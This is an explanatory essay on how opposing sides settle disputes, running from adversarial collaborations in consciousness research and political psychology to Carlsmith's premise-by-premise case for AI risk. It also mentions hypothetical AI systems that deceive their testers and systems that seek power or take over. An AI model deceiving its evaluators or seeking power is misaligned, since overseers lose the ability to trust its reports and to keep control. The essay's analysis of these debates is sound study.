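Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the plan for the test. Their co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support integrated information theory. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* describes three points on which the theories disagreed:

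| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Does conscious perception require prefrontal activity? | Yes | No |
| How long does the related activity last? | It comes in short bursts | It continues |
| Which areas connect with one another? | Sensory areas and the prefrontal cortex | Only areas towards the back |

Supporters of both theories and a neutral group of researchers agreed beforehand which results would count as passing or failing. They then recorded the brain activity of 256 people with three methods. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*, again with Dehaene, Tononi and Koch as co-authors.

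*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction fully succeeded. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but the researchers didn't find one. Their instruments could probably have detected it, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared, and other parts of the brain responded when it disappeared. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronization among areas at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find either.

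The researchers as a group declined to name a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. This was possible because researchers need extra assumptions to predict a particular brain signal from a theory of consciousness, and they can blame a failed prediction on one of those assumptions rather than on the theory's central claims.

Suppose a prediction is 95% likely to succeed if a theory and its extra assumptions are all true, and 50% likely otherwise. If we are certain of the assumptions, a failure is ten times as likely when the theory is false as when it is true. If we are only 50% sure of them, that factor falls to about 1.8. An equally good experiment therefore gives much weaker evidence about the theory when we are unsure of the assumptions.

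The two sides have responded by planning more tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Its members include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, another supporter of the workspace theory. If a theory failed several tests and its supporters needed a new excuse each time, that would count against it more than a single failure would. AI researchers can also run a series of experiments on current models, but they would need extra assumptions to apply the results to much more capable models, and those assumptions are a large part of the dispute.

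### Agreeing on the measurement but not its meaning

Political psychologists had argued for decades about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are about equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. A researcher who hadn't published in support of any of the three views analysed the data.

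The opponents first listed 44 ways earlier researchers had measured rigidity and discarded any that one of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it. The variety of measures could explain part of the old dispute, since researchers who measure rigidity differently can get different results without anyone making a mistake.

They then surveyed about 2,000 people to find pairs of political statements that were fair to both sides, and sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. One pair was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Across two studies, 6,181 participants rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again.

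| Average movement towards the evidence | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 20.4 points | 17.7 points |
| Second study | 14.7 points | 12.8 points |

Conservatives moved only slightly less than liberals, and people at the extremes only slightly less than moderates. In the combined data, a one standard deviation increase in conservatism was associated with about one point less movement, and the same increase in extremism with 1 to 1.5 points less.

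All the opponents accepted these numbers. But Bowes and colleagues expected that people who think conservatives are more rigid would see reasonably strong support for their view, because the difference was in that direction in both studies. People who think the two groups are equally rigid could also claim support, because the difference was almost zero. The opponents had deliberately not decided in advance how large a difference would matter, so the experiment couldn't settle whether this one did. They did agree that researchers should stop asking which group is more rigid in general and instead study when political views make people rigid.

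Disputes about AI risk could easily end the same way. Both sides might agree that AI models deceive their testers 2% of the time but disagree about whether that is alarming. Agreeing beforehand on what such a rate would mean is therefore as important as agreeing on how to measure it.

### Using AI to help opponents design a test

In a project published in June 2026, AI helped opponents decide what to test. They disagreed about why people overestimate how many faces in a picture belong to an ethnic minority. One question was whether people overestimate even more when the faces come from a group that is also a minority where they live.

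In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract each side's claims, identify the main disagreements and suggest experiments. The researchers improved the suggestions and ran two experiments, which varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and that of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community. The two camps' levels of confidence in the main hypotheses were closer after they saw the results.

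This outcome is better than the consciousness project's, though the AI may not be the reason. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, and their question was unusually easy to test. An experimenter can change the faces in a picture and recruit people from different communities, so the experiment measures almost exactly what the two sides disagreed about.

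AI could probably help people who disagree about AI risk organize their claims, if both sides trusted the model to be fair. It is less clear that AI could find a decisive test, because the two sides can't experiment directly on the systems they disagree about.

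## Which parts of the disagreement argument can settle

Argument works best on questions where someone with the right answer can show others why it is right. Logic puzzles are like this, and so are some parts of the dispute over AI risk, such as whether two people mean the same thing by "catastrophe". Most of the forecasts at the centre of the dispute are not, because people can follow each other's reasoning about them and still have no way to check the conclusions.

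### When discussion leads a group to the right answer

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis called this property "demonstrability" and gave four conditions for it. The group must agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to find the answer. Members who are wrong must be able to recognize the right answer when someone proposes it. A member who has the right answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

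The Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, can meet all four conditions. In one version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must work out which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

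In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that about 9% of people solved the task alone, compared with 70% in discussion groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) describes later experiments with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

Psychologists call the usual pattern "truth wins", meaning that a group adopts the right answer if even one member understands it. That may not explain the whole improvement, because if 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a random group of five will include a solver only 38% of the time. Some of Moshman and Geil's groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members would have reached alone.

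Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to persuade others and to assess what others tell them would explain this. A person thinking alone tends to collect reasons for a first guess, whereas in a discussion somebody else looks for the flaws. This only works if the participants are trying to convince each other. In a 2018 ProSocial World interview about their book, presidential debates are described as unrepresentative because the debaters are "playing to the gallery".

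*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested whether groups do well just by following their most confident member, who is often right. In the study, 42 students tried three short puzzles and then read printed arguments by earlier participants. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the students had to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though many people say ten. Students who had a puzzle wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it 45% of the time. Nobody who had the right answer switched to a wrong one. The printed arguments gave no sign of how confident their writers were, so the students were probably responding to the reasoning itself.

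Confidence can still lead groups to the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. In another experiment, people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it.

Massolo and colleagues asked Argentine students, working alone or in groups, whether the conclusions of eight arguments followed logically. Groups were right about valid arguments 81% of the time, compared with 68% for individuals. But when an argument was invalid and its conclusion was believable, groups were right about 50% of the time, compared with 61% for individuals. One such argument was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. If everyone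 in a group already believes the conclusion, perhaps nobody looks hard for the flaw. A discussion among people who all fear AI, or who all think the fear is silly, could have the same weakness.

The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is much less demonstrable than the answer to a card puzzle. Nobody has enough information to work it out, and a listener who heard the right answer would have no reliable way to recognize it. *The more the merrier?* points out that the "truth wins" process doesn't apply when group members can't recognize a correct solution. This may also be why ten minutes of group discussion didn't help the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments, who had to assess claims they couldn't check themselves.

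When an answer can be demonstrated, it may not matter much whether people cooperate or compete. Massolo and colleagues cite evidence that competition between group members also improves performance on the Wason task. An advocate gains little by arguing selectively when everyone can see that the 7 card has to be turned over. The choice between debate and dialectic probably matters more when listeners can't check the answer.

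Some methods improve groups' numerical estimates even when nobody can prove the answer. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which some groups shared their initial estimates, while others divided the problem into smaller estimates and calculated the answer from those. The groups that divided the problem did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who used the method alone didn't get the same benefit, so some of the improvement seems to come from discussing the parts.

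### An argument in six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for AI risk into parts in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them carry out those plans. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply the probabilities together:

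| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause great damage | 65% | 14% |
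| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The layout lets a critic say exactly where they disagree. Someone who gives the third premise 80% and accepts the rest doubles the final probability to about 10%. Raising the last premise to 100% hardly changes it. So two people with an hour to discuss Carlsmith's argument should probably spend it on the third and fifth premises, where his probabilities are lowest and a different opinion can raise the final probability most.

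Reviewers of the report gave overall estimates from far below 1% to above 75%. Anyone above 75% must give every premise a probability above 75%, with an average above 95%, and so must reject both of Carlsmith's 40% figures by a wide margin. An estimate of 1% requires much less extreme views, since six premises at about 46% each are enough. It could also come from thinking five premises almost certain and one very unlikely. Two people who estimate 1% may therefore disagree about every premise, much as LeCun and Mitchell took the same side in Toronto for different reasons.

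Multiplication also turns moderate disagreements into large ones:

| Probability of each of six premises | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

If one person gives each of six premises 80% and another gives each 40%, they differ by a factor of two on each premise but by a factor of 64 once the probabilities are multiplied. In conversation, neither would sound especially extreme about any single premise. Such differences could produce much of the spread in estimates of AI risk without any single crux.

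Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can also understate a risk. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is Nate Silver's 2015 analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Multiplying the overall chances of each step can give the wrong answer, because the steps often depend on a common factor. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of six bad steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each step then has an overall chance of 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. The correct chance that all six happen is about 27%, because in the hard case they all happen more than half the time.

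Carlsmith's method avoids this in principle, since each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. In the example, once five bad steps have happened, control is almost certainly hard, so the sixth step has a 90% chance. But people struggle to imagine a world where five alarming things have already happened and to estimate what would happen next, so they may stay close to their original 60%.

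The answer can also be low because the list covers only one route to disaster. A person could reject the third premise completely and still worry that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. But a detailed story can seem more probable than it is, because each step sounds reasonable and listeners forget that all of them have to happen. A useful check is to estimate the whole risk directly as well and, if the two answers differ greatly, to look for the premise responsible.

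Sceptical arguments benefit from the same treatment. Mitchell claimed in Toronto that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises behind this claim. One is that such talk has certain effects, including more hype and investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. Another is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from real harms that AI causes today.

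Putting the argument in this form makes it easier to see what evidence it needs. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on current problems. Their criticism of the evidence seems right, though executives might still have used fears of extinction to influence policy.

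### Five kinds of premise

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sorted premises about AI risk into five kinds: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They used AI models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, released between 2018 and March 2026, and to fill in premises that speakers seemed to assume. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked.

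The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including arguments by people who had never met. They found 7,526 pairs with conclusions that one person couldn't consistently hold. For each pair, they looked for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain if the others disappeared. If people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it, the shares would match the right-hand column:

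| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | About 4% | About 5% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. People talked a lot about current facts but disagreed about them relatively little.

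One comparison was between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that people can't control superintelligence permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually and, as he did in Toronto, relies on good AI systems to stop bad ones. He notes that people have developed countermeasures after earlier technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that people would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe, so earlier recoveries are a poor guide. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to AI.

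Nearly half the root disagreements about jobs were over forecasts. Disputes about AI companions involved relatively more disagreement over values and definitions, though the sample was too small to be sure of this. About a quarter of the opposing arguments about companions directly contradicted each other, compared with 82% of those about existential risk.

These results fit the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that its two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen, but the results have important limits. Guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of informed people, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. The researchers also counted disagreements without measuring how much each affected anyone's probability of a catastrophe, and one causal disagreement could matter more than ten others. And people who agree that extinction would be terrible may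 still disagree about how much risk is worth taking to cure diseases sooner, a question that barely comes up while discussing how large the risk is.

Here is roughly what could settle each kind of disagreement about AI:

| Kind of premise | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Is it an existential catastrophe if AI rules but billions of people live well? | Agreeing on the wording |
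| Current fact | How often does a particular model deceive its testers? | Looking it up or measuring it |
| Causal claim | Would many good AIs make a failure recoverable? | Research, if somebody can design a fair test |
| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | Waiting, and updating as evidence arrives |
| Value judgement | How much risk is worth taking for the benefits? | Negotiation, or showing someone a conflict with their other values |

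The disagreements that argument alone can settle are mainly about definitions. Settling these is worthwhile because both sides often confuse terms. Swoboda and colleagues found that an article by Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" for the same thing, and that critics of the idea that AI poses such risks mix up similar terms. However, agreeing on definitions doesn't settle which outcome deserves most attention. For example, two people may quickly distinguish extinction from permanent loss of control but still disagree for years about how bad permanent loss of control would be.

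Argument can narrow a disagreement about causal claims even when it can't end it. Yampolskiy can fairly get LeCun to concede that history includes only technological failures that humanity survived. That concession weakens the historical evidence without showing that a failure of AI would be unrecoverable. Both would then need some other reason for their view of whether people could recover, which is a smaller and more useful question to investigate.

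Sorting claims this way also helps with policy arguments. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP split the letter into claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building an option to pace it is a good response. Later evidence may resolve doubts about the timing, but measuring AI progress won't resolve the objection that the option would give governments too much power.

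### Whether some disagreements are too deep for argument

The philosopher Robert Fogelin claimed in "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985) that argument can't settle some disputes. An ordinary argument relies on beliefs and ways of settling questions that both people share, and in a deep disagreement these are what they disagree about. One of his examples was abortion, where people can agree on every biological fact and still disagree about whether the fetus has the moral standing of a person. Such a disagreement can arise even when neither side is stupid, biased or careless. Fogelin thought the two sides could still persuade each other, but not by giving reasons that the other had to accept.

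Richard Feldman replied in 2005 that argument can rationally resolve a disagreement even if neither person adopts the other's view. If the arguments on both sides are about equally good, or if neither person can defend their starting point against the other's, the reasonable response may be for both to suspend judgement.

Feldman's reply is attractive for AI risk, but it is harder to apply to probabilities than to beliefs that are simply true or false. If one person gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 20%, both could become less confident without knowing which number to adopt. People also can't avoid choosing how to act while they disagree, because a government that does nothing about AI until philosophers agree has still made a choice, which may be a bad one.

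Most disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe doesn't seem deep in Fogelin's sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups disagreed about how the world usually changes, but both accepted probability and evidence, and the median sceptic named a test result that would raise their estimate tenfold. Their different priors make agreement slow, possibly too slow to be useful, but still possible in principle.

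Disputes about AI companions are closer to Fogelin's examples. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argues that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers human interaction. According to Koçak and colleagues, Huberman questions whether feeling better because of an artificial partner is the kind of good people want from a relationship, but he doesn't contest the improvements Kuyda measured. Evidence of a larger improvement therefore wouldn't answer his objection.

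Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes over forecasts and causes may turn into conflicts of identity and value. If worrying about AI becomes part of belonging to a political party, its members will have more reason to defend forecasts of AI risk and less reason to find out whether they are right.

### Evidence that both sides can explain

Waiting settles a disagreement about a forecast only if the two sides expect different events. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop CSET held in July 2025 about AI doing AI research. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress towards superintelligence, while the other expected slower progress that would stop short of human ability in some important areas. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how the automation would proceed.

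Toner and colleagues describe four of these pictures. In an "explosion", AI does a growing share of the work and progress keeps accelerating, while in a "fizzle" the share grows but progress levels off, much as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. In the third, named after Amdahl's law in computing, the work AI can't do holds back everything else. In the "expanding pie", automation keeps revealing new kinds of work that only humans can do, so research speeds up but still needs people.

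Amdahl's law is easy to express in numbers. If AI instantly does a share *p* of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*)

Research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work and ten times as fast when AI does 90%. It then can't go any faster until AI takes over some of the remaining 10%. Someone who expects an explosion concludes from the 90% figure that full automation is close, while someone who expects a bottleneck asks why people are still doing the other 10%. All four pictures predict that AI's share will rise at first, so an early rise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly move anyone from one picture to another.

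Both groups could also explain evidence that seemed to go against them. At the time of the workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. This could mean that they lacked general intelligence, or only that they needed better software tools, in which case performance would soon jump. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect slow progress can say that these tasks were automated first because they were easy to describe and mark. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

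These explanations may be right, since some bottlenecks are temporary and the first tasks to be automated are usually easier than the rest. The explanations become excuses when nobody can say what would count against them. Someone who blames poor software tools should be able to say how well the models will perform once the tools improve, and by when. Someone who thinks only the easy tasks have been automated should name the hard ones before AI attempts them.

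Some evidence could distinguish between the pictures. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do, which would support the expanding pie picture. They also rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting the direction of an entire research programme. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next may indicate when it will reach the top. But there may be little evidence about the top levels until shortly before full automation, when people would have the least time to use it.

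### Patel's change of mind

Some people did change their forecasts in late 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explained on 13 November why he now expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. An undated description of his appearance on the Limitless Podcast gives an earlier, more cautious forecast of a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040.

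Patel attributes the change, which took about three months, to debating the question with people on and off his podcast and to watching AI get better at tasks with checkable answers, above all mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, one had taken 88 hours to solve Navier-Stokes, the problem Alexander mentioned to Pinker.

We can't infer much about AI research from that result alone, so Patel also needed a causal argument connecting the two. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepted this, but pointed out that AI had solved Navier-Stokes without those abilities. He then argued that AI research depends on them even less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies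 will use any method that improves a model. Persistently trying many well-defined ideas could therefore be enough for AI research.

So it seems that events changed Patel's mind only in combination with an argument about what they meant. We also can't learn from his account how much the debates contributed, because people often don't know what changed their minds. The conversations weren't a balanced sample either. Larsen, a member of the *AI 2027* team, helped Patel research and write significant parts of the essay. The essay could still be right, but Patel's new forecast partly repeats the *AI 2027* team's view and shouldn't count as fully independent support for it.

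Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, saw much of the same progress and drew different conclusions in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He agreed that models would be superhuman at certain kinds of engineering within a few years, but he expected this to make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. If AI takes over research engineering in 2027, Lambert and Patel could therefore both feel vindicated. They disagree about whether faster engineering leads to AI of a different kind, and only that outcome would count against Lambert's forecast.

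Patel's readers raised similar doubts, and he answered some of them in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One was that improving a score is easier than finding one that captures intelligence and that an AI can't improve by cheating. Patel suggested several measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would make good tests, because someone who thinks AI is only getting better at narrow tasks should expect it to fail them.

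The same reader also asked where AI would get the data it needs to improve. Patel reported a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. This could have weakened his case, because collecting real-world data is one of the bottlenecks that sceptics expect. But he said that most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This claim is more specific than either side's original position, and further studies could test it.

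In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other changes of mind that followed METR's report on Anthropic. Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff in his discussions with Yudkowsky, now thought that very rapid progress was close and that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics who hadn't been persuaded.

Most of this evidence is about how soon powerful AI will arrive, which is only the first of Carlsmith's six premises. Someone who accepted all his original figures and then became certain of that premise would raise their overall estimate of the risk from about 5% to 8%. The mathematical results are almost no evidence for or against the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Faster progress might raise some of the later figures by leaving people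 less time to correct mistakes, but that is another causal claim that needs its own argument.
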